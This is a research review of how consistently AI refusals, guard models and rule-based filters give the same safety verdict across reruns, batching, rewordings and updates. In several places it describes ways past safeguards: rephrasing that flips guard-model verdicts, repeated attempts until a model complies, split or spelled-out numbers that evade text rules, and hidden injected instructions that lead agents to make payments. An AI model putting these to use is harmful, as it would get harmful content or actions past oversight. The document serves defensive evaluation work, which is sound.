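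Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests, with an average SSI of 0.57, and 89% of them were unstable. The 118 prompts about hacking averaged 0.86, and 22% were unstable. The 15 self-harm prompts averaged 0.99, and none was unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a protected text is harmful at all. The category figures are approximate. Together with the misinformation figures, they imply about 132 unstable prompts, while the highest share Larsen gives for the whole set corresponds to 125. Still, the differences between categories are large enough to show that a flip rate depends heavily on what the test set contains. The online shop, which filters for self-harm, can't assume that a quarter of its cases will flip, but 15 prompts are too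 few to conclude that almost none will.

Some of the flips come from the grader. Larsen had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models, and the two graders agreed on 89.1% of them. Because both label most responses as refusals, they would agree on about 71.2% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (89.1 − 71.2) / (100 − 71.2) = 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Switching graders raised the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B over all 20 runs from 27.3% to 32%.

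When a model's responses to a prompt are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text in all five runs for 154 prompts. The Claude grader, which ran at temperature 1, gave mixed labels to nine of them (5.8%). Qwen 2.5's flip rate at temperature 0 was 9.2%, so if those prompts are typical, more than half of its flips may be grader noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the grader gave mixed labels to one of 643 such prompts, so nearly all of that model's flips involved a change in the text.

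Larsen also estimated how many responses per prompt a tester needs by drawing small random samples of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and checking whether each sample's majority label matched the full set's.

| Setting | One response | Three responses | Larsen's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% | one |
| Temperature 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% | three |
| Temperature 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% | more than three |
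| Temperature 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% | more than three |
| Mixed temperatures | 92.5% | 95.1% | ten (97.8%) |

*Share of prompts on which the sample's majority label matches that of the full set.*

These percentages are somewhat inflated because each small sample is part of the set it is compared with. The majority label is also a questionable target for safety, because a prompt with 13 refusals and 7 compliances counts as refused. Across the four models, Larsen found 454 prompt-model pairs with at least one full compliance. For these pairs, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

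### Refusals when only the batch changes

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, by the independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar, combines four studies that keep the temperature at 0 and vary how the server batches requests. Kadadekar compares each prompt's label under one serving condition with its label under another, using ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control for the safety prompts. If batching disturbs a model's output in general, labels for both kinds of prompt should flip about equally often.

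In the first study, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32, safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%. An automated scorer had assigned the labels, so Kadadekar had one person read 63 of the candidate flips. Of these, 17 were real changes of behaviour and 46 were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at roughly 0.16%. That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions, so scoring errors may explain most of the apparent fragility of safety answers.

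The second study supports the same conclusion. Across 15 models, safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Safety flip rates ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% between models, and Kadadekar found no evidence that the type of safety training explained the variation. A much better predictor was how often batching changed a model's output text at all (a correlation of 0.91), which a team can measure by comparing strings, without labels or a grader. Kadadekar did not check these flips by hand, so the higher rates may again include scoring errors.

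In the third study, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared a batch of eight and found no overall effect. However, the study could only have detected a difference of at least 4.7 percentage points, nine times the uncorrected rate in the first study, so an effect as small as the one from batch size would have gone unnoticed. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 were in the unsafe direction. Among the 15 models, by contrast, changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse (159 against 81), so flips have no consistent direction across the studies.

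The kernel experiment covered 55 selected cases, all of which had flipped in earlier runs. Ordinary kernels produced 22 label changes and 25 changed texts, while batch-invariant kernels produced none of either. The text counts are the stronger evidence because they require no scorer. Even with ordinary kernels, 33 of the 55 cases did not flip again, so a tester who repeats a comparison to confirm a single flip will often fail.

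### Why the two results are so far apart

Larsen's 24.9% is about 150 times Kadadekar's 0.16%. A rough conversion shows how much of the difference comes from how they count.

| What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Larsen: any change in 20 runs at four temperatures | 24.9% |
| Larsen: any change in five runs at temperature 0 | 7.8% |
| The same, as disagreement between two runs (estimate) | about 4% |
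| The same, with two labels instead of three (estimate) | about 2% to 3% |
| Kadadekar: safety labels, automated scoring | 0.51% |
| Kadadekar: after manual review | about 0.16% |

Temperature accounts for the largest step in the estimate. The step from three labels to two relies on Larsen's finding that the 24.9% falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. It assumes that merging labels has the same proportional effect at temperature 0, which Larsen did not test. More labels mean more boundaries that a small shift can cross. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, found that changing the batch in sentiment analysis flipped 6.2% to 7.8% of predictions with five possible labels but only about 3.1% with two, even though the logits moved about half as far in the five-label task. An allow-or-block filter has one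 boundary, so two-label rates are the better guide.

The two automated measurements differ by a factor of three to five, probably because they used different prompts and models. Copyright requests make up 13% of Larsen's set, while Kadadekar's safety prompts are harmful instructions, jailbreaks and questions that probe for social bias. The models in Kadadekar's first study are also much smaller than Larsen's. When Kadadekar repeated that study on an enriched subset of the prompts, the rate for safety labels rose from 0.51% to 1.68%.

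The last step corrects for scoring errors, and Larsen's figures include no such correction. The scoring errors also differ. Kadadekar's automated scorer can mistake a reworded refusal for a change of behaviour, while Larsen's grader, which scores by meaning, sometimes gives the same text two labels. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both graders agreed, the flip rate for the two models concerned fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as grader noise, because the filtering may also remove borderline responses that really did vary.

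### Repeated runs of guard models and moderation services

Neither study reports how often a guard model changes its verdict. Few researchers have published results from repeated runs of safety filters, and most of them report how much an overall score changed rather than how many verdicts did.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured this most directly by testing Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The test set contained 2,332 synthetic cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages, about half of them harmful. Many of the harmless cases were hard by design, such as a scam message edited just enough to make it innocent. Tuzhykov sent every case to the same release of the service three times and counted a message as flagged if the service recommended some action on it. The decision differed between runs for 74 cases (3.2%).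 Each of these cases disagrees in two of the three pairs of runs, so two runs disagreed on 2.1% of cases on average. The experiment can't show whether sampling, rounding or something else in the service caused the differences. The company that commissioned the study was working for the vendor, although the vendor had no editorial control.

Most of these flips did not show in the overall score. Between the second and third runs, 45 decisions changed, 40 of them on harmful cases. Because 22 harmful cases gained a flag and 18 lost one, the share of harmful cases flagged rose only from 90.2% to 90.5%. The share varied more in smaller categories. For English bullying messages, it fell from 89.1% in the first run to 85.7% in the second. A tester who had installed an update between those two runs might well have attributed the drop to it.

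*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar rate for a different kind of filter, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The experiment sampled the reasoning five times for each input at a moderate temperature, and any two samples led to different verdicts for 2.5% of texts. Its purpose was to show that the written reasoning has little influence on the verdict, which the model has mostly settled before it starts writing.

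*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports the broadest set of repeated runs. It compares guard models, moderation services and general chat models prompted to act as filters. The team ran nearly all of them five times on 1,400 user messages and 1,300 exchanges between a user and a model, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The standard deviation of accuracy was never above 0.74 percentage points, which the team calls negligible. That is a fair description for ranking filters, which is their purpose, but a small deviation in accuracy does not show that few verdicts flipped.

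If messages flip independently of each other, the expected number of flips (messages on which two runs disagree) is twice the variance of the number of messages blocked. This is because a message that the filter blocks with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance and flips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the 95% interval for the share of harmful messages detected was ±0.6 points over the five runs. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 messages out of 1,100, and so about 2 × 5² = 50 flips between any two runs, or nearly 5% of the harmful messages. For Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, the interval was ±0.1 points, which implies only one or two flips. Standard deviations from five runs are imprecise, so these estimates give little more than the order of magnitude.

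| System | What varied | Cases on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models' refusals (Larsen) | sampling at temperature 1, grader | 6% to 12% (estimate) |
| Chat models' refusals (Larsen) | computation at temperature 0, grader | 2% to 6% (estimate) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (Waibl and colleagues) | repeated runs at temperature 0 | about 5% of harmful messages (estimate) |
| Reasoning guard model (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*) | sampled reasoning | 2.5% |
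| Tuteliq Detect (Tuzhykov) | repeated calls to one release | 2.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Waibl and colleagues) | repeated runs at temperature 0 | about 0.1% of harmful messages (estimate) |

Other measurements support the low figure for filters that return a score or a short label. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports how much the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, varied over five runs. The spread was 0.00 points for OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective and the first three versions of Llama Guard. Changed verdicts could cancel out and leave F1 the same, but this is unlikely to happen in every run for every system. General models prompted to act as filters varied by up to 0.75 points. In an *LPG* (2026) experiment with sampling deliberately switched on, a model that gave a short verdict still scored the same on practically every run. However, the experiment used only 200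 cases, and the least consistent of the five models had a 95% interval of ±1.34 points.

How close the test cases lie to the threshold matters as much as the type of filter. In the sentiment experiments in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, batching in BF16 changed 30.6% of labels when the probabilities of the two most likely labels differed by less than 0.01, compared with 0.18% when they differed by 0.25 or more. Waibl and colleagues left borderline messages out of their test sets, so their intervals describe a filter's behaviour on clear cases. They ran their jailbreak tests only once and caution that results may vary more there, since jailbreaks tend to lie closer to the boundary. There is least evidence on borderline messages like the shop's refund complaint.

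A filter can also fail to give a verdict. When Waibl and colleagues used OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-oss-20b as a filter, it refused to answer, broke off or replied unintelligibly on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 user messages, depending on the run, even at temperature 0. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the average was about 9. The detection rates exclude these messages, but a live filter has to handle them. If the surrounding code allows any message without a verdict, a harmful message that is blocked on one run will be allowed on the next if the filter fails to give a verdict.

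Runs made in quick succession may also understate how much results vary over several months. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a single run from about six months earlier. Most systems stayed within two points, and changes in the test software explained most of the larger shifts. But GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful user messages fell by 4.3 points even though the model's name had not changed, and they could not identify why.

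Measuring the noise floor helps to separate such shifts from chance. Tuzhykov sent the test set again the day after the three runs, when Tuteliq had a new release in place. Among the 443 cases where the request was exactly the same as before, 18 harmful messages gained a flag and 2 lost one. Between the second and third runs on the old release, 2 had gained a flag and 4 had lost one. Tuzhykov concludes that the release itself changed the filter's behaviour, in this instance mostly for the better.

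## What can be verified about rule-based checks that cannot be verified about learned ones?

The shop's card-number rule has a noise floor of zero. If the filter blocks the dummy number once, it will do so on every later run of the same version, so the tester needs only one run per case and can attribute any flip to a change. The tester can also trace failures to the code that causes them. If the filter allows the dummy number when a customer types it with hyphens, for example, the tester can repeat the failure at will and step through the code to find the line that skips spaces between digits but not hyphens.

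A tester can read a rule's code and work out its verdict on messages that nobody has tried. Even if a guard model is fully deterministic and, like a rule, returns the same verdict on every rerun, the tester has to run it on a message to learn its verdict and can't trace a wrong verdict to a line of code.

### Boundary cases and proofs

The Luhn checksum doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. The dummy number gives 30, and the same number ending in 2 gives 31.

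If the rule covers runs of 13 to 19 digits, the cases most likely to expose a mistake are valid numbers of 13 and 19 digits, which it should block, and runs of 12 and 20, which it should ignore. The tester can add one case for each separator the code accepts and one for each of the ten possible final digits. For a guard model, no one can list in advance the messages that will score just above or just below the threshold.

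A short argument can prove that a rule has certain properties for every input, even when there are too many inputs to test, as with the 10^16 strings of 16 digits. The doubling step in the Luhn checksum turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are all different. Replacing any single digit therefore changes the total by between 1 and 9, and a total that was a multiple of 10 no longer is. So the rule never blocks a valid card number in which the customer has mistyped one digit. The same arithmetic shows that swapping two different neighbouring digits also makes the number invalid, unless they are 0 and 9, an exception that random testing might miss.

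Software can search for such exceptions automatically. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) surveys the development of one such tool, a bounded model checker. The tool unrolls a program's loops a fixed number of times, adds the claim that the desired property fails, and passes the resulting formula to a solver. Any values that satisfy the formula are a failing input. If none exist, the property holds up to that number of steps. For the card rule, 19 steps would cover every run of digits it accepts. In Ethereum's reference code, which dozens of engineers had reviewed, ESBMC found a division by zero that the maintainers confirmed. The tool's lead developer co-wrote the survey.

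### Adding a rule never unblocks anything

Another provable property reduces the work of regression testing. Suppose a filter blocks a message *x* whenever at least one rule in a set *R* fires on it. A developer then adds a rule to *R*, giving a larger set *R′*.

1. Suppose the old filter blocks *x*. Then some rule *r* in *R* fires on *x*.
2. Since *R′* contains *R*, the rule *r* is also in *R′*, and it still fires on *x*.
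3. So the new filter blocks *x* too.

After adding a rule, the tester can skip every case that the old version correctly blocked. The only possible regression is that the new rule blocks harmless messages the old version allowed.

The proof assumes that each rule's result depends only on the message and that no rule can override another. It fails if the developer adds an exemption, such as one that passes any number following the words "order number". It also fails if a new rule changes the text before the other rules run, such as by deleting long runs of digits. A reviewer can check whether the assumptions hold by reading the code alone.

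A classifier that returns a score has one comparable guarantee, which is that a stricter threshold never unblocks a message. A guard model that takes a written policy as input has no guarantee of this kind, because it processes the policy and the customer's message together. If the shop adds a paragraph about gift-card fraud, the verdict on a self-harm message may shift in either direction, so the tester has to rerun all the tests.

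### Turning a written policy into rules

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does this for AI agents. The compiled rules check tool calls, the commands an agent uses to book flights, send money or delete files. A language model helps write the rules, but code alone then decides whether to allow each call, in about three microseconds.

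Each rule specifies a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. Some rules block a call while the condition holds. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights. Other rules block a call until the condition holds, such as a rule that the customer must confirm a booking. The model can choose only from a fixed list of 34 conditions across three customer-service domains, and a programmer wrote the code that evaluates each one. That code uses tool results and the user's own messages, never the agent's claims.

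The model's answers vary even at temperature 0, so the compiler extracts rules from the policy five times. Code then checks each candidate rule against the list of available tools and two small tables, one showing which tools can satisfy a condition and the other showing which inputs the condition reads. After these checks, the compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the samples. Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and counted the defects.

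| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Customers must log in before any action, including logging in | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for a lookup | Customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an input the tool lacks | Insurance rule guards the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | Log-in required where no log-in tool exists | 5 | 0 |
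| Rule guards all tools and cannot be narrowed | Compensation rule applied to every tool | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

*Defective candidates across five samples. Many of the candidates are duplicates.*

The compiler repairs some defects with simple set operations. For the log-in rule, it removes the tools that satisfy the condition from the set of tools that the rule guards, so customers can log in again. It rejects candidates it can't repair. After the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

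To see what these checks prevent, the researchers extracted a separate pool of candidates and compiled it with and without them. Without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work properly. With all the checks, no rules were faulty in this way, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the researchers counted the same kinds of fault that the checks remove. A larger commercial model also made such mistakes, including a rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools.

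The checks test each rule separately, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other, leaving the agent unable to satisfy either.

### Replaying recorded conversations before release

A rule can work as written and still misstate the policy. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues replay recorded conversations in which an agent without rules completed its task, and count how many of the agent's tool calls the new rules would have refused. They flag any combination of rule and tool that refuses at least 90% of calls.

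In a trial with a telecom policy, the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. On replay, the rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests, so the researchers flagged it. The same condition also applied to the tool for reactivating a phone line, but it refused none of the 44 calls there, so only its use on payment requests needed repair.

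Replay needs no calls to a language model, and the rules give exact verdicts on the recorded events. But a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, and replay tests only the tools that the agent used. For the airline and retail rules, no refusal rate reached 90%. The highest was 5 refusals in 6 calls to the booking tool, and one airline tool had no calls to replay.

In live tests, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy, as measured by a separate set of hand-written rules, fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline's initial rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3% if the policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several changes. Outsiders can inspect the compiled rules but cannot regenerate them, because the compiler is proprietary.

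*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules by hand. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. One example intercepts money transfers, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules in the study. For simulated household robots, these had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. On the usual definitions, about 1 alarm in 23 was false, and the rules missed 29% of the hazards. In the other tests, o1's rules caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

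Rerunning such rules would not catch the missing 29%, because a rule that misses a case will miss it on every run. Some AgentSpec rules can also lead to different results when they fire on the same event, because they respond by having a language model reconsider the action.

### Wrong, incomplete and easy to evade

The airline rule about basic economy tickets was wrong. The policy lets these customers change cabin if they keep their flights, but the rule blocked that too. The static checks and the replay both missed the mistake, and the hand-written rules could not reveal it because they contained the same mistake. Yu and colleagues found it when they asked a language model to review a sample of refusals, and they confirmed four false refusals.

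In another audit, the researchers compared the hand-written rules with Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on calls that changed something. The two disagreed 77 times on the clauses the rules covered. The transcripts showed that the model was wrong in 30 cases and the rules in 3, and 43 of the remaining 44 depended on how to interpret the policy. Four times, the model judged a booking made 23 hours earlier to be too old for a 24-hour cancellation window, a mistake a correct date comparison can't make. But the model's verdicts also helped the researchers find problems the rules missed, such as refunds sent to the wrong card.

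Proving that every rule works as written does not reveal which rules are missing. Of the 40 violations that the compiled retail rules let through, 21 concerned two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

Rewording can also defeat rules that search text. A customer who types "four one one one" or splits a card number across two messages gets past the shop's rule every time. Guard models can change their verdicts on reworded text too, but they do not depend on an exact pattern.

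Rules that check actions are harder to evade by rewording. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues hid malicious instructions in files the agent read. One rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before, however persuasive the hidden text was. With this and two other rules, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero in 288 trials. The protection was incomplete, because in 8 trials the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone already in the payment history.

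With rules of the same kind, an office-chat assistant completed 14.3% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 90.5% without them, because many of the tasks involved contacting people or opening links that the user had not named.

### How rule systems lose repeatability

A rule always gives the same verdict only if all its inputs stay the same, and those inputs can include more than the message. A 24-hour cancellation rule also depends on the current time, so a test case with a fixed booking time can pass today and fail tomorrow. The banking rule depends on payment history, so it may refuse a recipient in the morning and accept the same recipient after a payment that afternoon.

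Stored state can even invalidate the proof that adding a rule unblocks nothing. In NOMOS, each change to a booking uses up the customer's confirmation. Suppose the customer says "yes" once and the agent attempts two changes. The rules allow the first and block the second. If a new rule blocks the first change, and a blocked attempt doesn't use up the confirmation, the second change goes through.

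Software libraries and text normalisation (converting different forms of a character into one) are easier to overlook. In Python 3, the usual search pattern for a digit also matches the wide digits that some Asian keyboards produce, while in JavaScript it matches only the ordinary 0 to 9. Moving the card rule from one language to the other without first normalising the text will therefore change the rule's verdicts on text containing wide digits, even if the pattern stays the same.

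Testers can restore a rule-based check's repeatability by fixing the clock, storing the state and lists it uses with each case, and recording the library versions. The effect of other users' requests on a guard model is also a hidden input, but customers of a hosted service cannot see or store it.

### Proofs about classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) weaken the contrast between rules and learned filters by proving statements about classifiers. Their proofs cover only the last step of the computation from text to verdict, because the whole computation is too complex for existing methods. By that step, the model has already turned the text into a list of numbers *x*. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum *z* into a score with the logistic function σ. It labels the text harmful if the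 score is above a threshold.

The researchers ran 10,000 toxic statements through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting points. A box sets a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each coordinate. The lowest sum anywhere in it is

z_min = Σ min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier labels every point in the box harmful, including untested points. For example, suppose there are two coordinates with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. If the first runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest sum is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the box passes this check. If the second coordinate can reach 4, the lowest sum is −2, the score is 0.12 and the box fails the check.

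The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed, whether one large box or several small ones enclosed the harmful points. These failures are less informative than they seem, because some of the toxic statements themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.070, and any box that contains such a point must fail. Running the statements through the classifiers would have exposed those misses. Still, the result shows how little a small test can guarantee, since the Llama classifier had recognised all 100 harmful texts in a separate test at the same threshold.

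Kezins and colleagues also calculated a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and worked out how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. They did this for the threshold with the best balance of errors and for a cautious one that missed none of the 100 harmful test texts.

| Classifier | Threshold | Fitted distribution recognised as harmful | Harmless texts flagged, of 100 |
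|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 (balanced) | 55% | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 (cautious) | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (balanced) | 90% | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 (cautious) | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 80% | 3 |

*The last column follows from the published precision and recall.*

BERT reaches 100% but also flags most harmless texts, and a classifier that flagged everything would reach 100% too. The percentages describe the fitted distributions, which may not match real messages well. At the balanced threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test texts, far more than the 55% figure would lead one to expect.

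Even if a box passed, that would prove little about text, because the proof does not cover the many layers that turn a message into a point. It therefore can't show that a new harmful message will land inside the box. When the researchers built a single box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 statements, it contained only 23% of the harmful texts they had held back. They also can't turn a failing point back into a message that a tester could inspect. The statements contained no encouragement of self-harm, so these certificates would give the shop no evidence about the messages that its guard model has to catch.

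### What certification asks of verification tools

In industries where software faults can kill people, engineers have to justify relying on a tool's verdict instead of checking by hand. Dantas and colleagues report that three safety standards increasingly accept formal verification (mathematical proof about software) as evidence: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general.

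Official documents support this for aircraft. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises DO-178C, its supplement on formal methods and DO-330, the companion standard on qualifying software tools. In the United States, applicants under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) are to meet the objectives set for their software's safety level and submit the supporting records, including those for tools where applicable. Both documents cover only aviation, so the survey is the only support here for the claim about ISO 26262 and IEC 61508.

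Dantas and colleagues call reproducibility "a regulatory requirement" in safety-critical settings, but they cite no clause of any standard. The DO-330 requirements they list suggest a practical reason to expect reproducibility. A developer must specify what the tool does, test it against that specification, track its faults and ensure that engineers use the version that passed. If a tool can return a different answer on the next run, passing a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

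Qualification also makes updates expensive, since every release that changes what the tool can do may need to be qualified again. Drone developers have complained that this prevents them from using helpful tools, according to FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper on aviation software standards. The survey recommends qualifying one stable version of ESBMC and continuing development on another.

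None of this binds an online shop, but a team that wants to work the same way can freeze its rules and the libraries they use. A team using a guard model would also have to freeze the weights, prompt, serving software and hardware, which customers of a hosted service cannot do.

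## What can a test compare a verdict with?

Code can check whether two verdicts are equal, but a tester also needs an oracle to determine which one is correct. For the shop's card rule, arithmetic is the oracle. For the self-harm model, people have to decide, and they may disagree. In *LLMの安全性における大規模人手評価*, Takahashi, Suzuki and Sekine had people mark 12 language models' answers to 183 questions. They argue that nobody can define safety from the top down, because its meaning forms through social consensus.

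Free text, such as a chatbot's reply or a guard model's rationale, is even harder to check. Requiring identical text is too strict. *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of graded answers rather than safety verdicts, restarted a language-model server and sent it the same requests again. The restart changed 24.56% of the texts but only 3.01% of the final answers and 1.38% of the marks. Code assigned the marks, and it gave the same ones when rerun on 10,140 stored results. No such code can decide whether a reply encourages self-harm, so testers have to rely on human labels, known relations between inputs or a model grader.

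### Human labels

A fixed label makes the marking repeatable, because the same verdict always gets the same mark. But every label answers a particular question. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that chat models gave to harmful requests. Labellers rated each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 (partial help with caveats) or higher counted as harmful. They judged whether the model went along with the request, not whether its instructions would work, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. A team concerned only with practical damage would label that code harmless, and both labels would be correct because they answer different questions. The shop's policy has to state which question its labels answer.

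The researchers labelled 2,370 of the replies themselves. Hired labellers, who first had to pass a quiz of ten examples, labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

Even if only 5% of all labels are wrong, the errors are probably concentrated among borderline cases, which are also the most likely to flip after an update. Suppose an update changes 40 verdicts, 30 for the better and 10 for the worse. If 5% of the labels on these cases are wrong, the test will report about 11 regressions, close to the true 10. If 30% are wrong, it will report about 16, of which seven will be real and nine will be improvements counted as regressions because their labels are wrong.

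When reviewers disagree, a team can use their most common answer as the reference, as Lyu and Rahmani (2026) do in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. This is simple, but a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote then produce the same label. A team can also leave out borderline messages, as Waibl and colleagues did in their comparison of filters. This gives cleaner labels but removes the cases where the filter is least reliable.

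Regression testing works better if the team stores the reviewers' votes with each label and reports split cases separately. The test fails if the new version gets a unanimous case wrong. If the verdict changes on a split case, the test records the change for a person to review. Some splits reveal gaps in the policy. If the policy does not mention quotations, for example, reviewers may disagree about a customer who quotes a song lyric about suicide, and more votes will not help. The policy's owner has to decide how to treat quotations, and the team then has to relabel every similar case.

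### Rewordings that should not change the verdict

A tester can know how two verdicts should relate without knowing what either should be. For example, "Waiting for this refund is killing me" and "The wait for this refund is killing me" should get the same verdict. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing. Some relations hold in only one direction. Adding encouragement of self-harm to a blocked message, for instance, should never make the filter allow it. Because the method needs no labels, a tester can generate thousands of cases with little effort.

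The method can't detect a filter that is consistently wrong. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, Llama Guard gave a safety score of 0.94 to a sexist remark about women and computer science, and 0.90 to a slangy rewording. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter allows both versions and therefore passes the test.

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often rewording changes the verdicts of six guard models. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to reword replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. They used the same model to discard rewordings that it classified as having a different meaning. They grouped the replies by each guard model's score for the original wording.

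| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

*Percentage of replies for which at least one rewording flipped the verdict.*

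Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change in the score is enough to cross the threshold. The flips in the confidently unsafe band are more worrying, because they suggest somebody could get a clearly blocked reply through by rephrasing it. But these rates probably come from very few replies. The paper does not give the counts, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14 and 53.12% is 17 out of 32, and the other rates in that column also match fractions with small denominators. The rates are also high because a single deviating rewording counts as a flip, as a single deviating response did in Larsen's study.

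A metamorphic test also depends on the rewordings not changing the correct verdict, and some of these did. Llama Guard scored "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" at 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" at 0.02. The first sentence reads like a legal notice and the second is a familiar xenophobic phrase, so a good guard model might well score them differently.

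Pinneri and Louizos checked their meaning filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, only 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only its most confident acceptances raised this to 92%, but the filter then accepted only 6.5% of the similar pairs. It should do better on real rewordings, because only a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were similar. If four in five generated rewordings kept the meaning, the published error rates imply that about 96% of the accepted ones would. A set of ten accepted rewordings would still have about a one-in-three chance of containing one with a different meaning, and the safety verdict could flip on that rewording.

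### Training away the flips

As a remedy, Pinneri and Louizos propose training the guard model to give every rewording in a set the same target score. Using the average as the target made the models more lenient, so they developed a target that depends on how the scores are spread. They convert each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and measure whether these have a long tail on one side. If a few rewordings score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so these outliers can't pull it upwards. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the spread is roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

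After this training, the flip rate fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by one to three percentage points for five models and hardly changed for the sixth. The sexist remark now scored 0.44 and its rewording 0.40, so the filter would block both. Each flip rate is an equally weighted average of the three bands, so it is not the share of all replies that flipped.

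The gains carried over only partly to styles not included in the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Across six models and three bands, 14 of the 18 flip rates fell and four rose. For the larger Granite Guardian, flips among confidently safe replies rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. A team that trains its filter this way should therefore test it on rewordings from a different source.

Flip rates by band can also improve without any change in verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by a constant and is unrelated to sampling temperature. For ShieldGemma, the flip rate in the ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3%. But dividing log-odds by a positive constant never moves a score across 0.5, so every verdict stayed the same. The missing flips must have moved to other bands.

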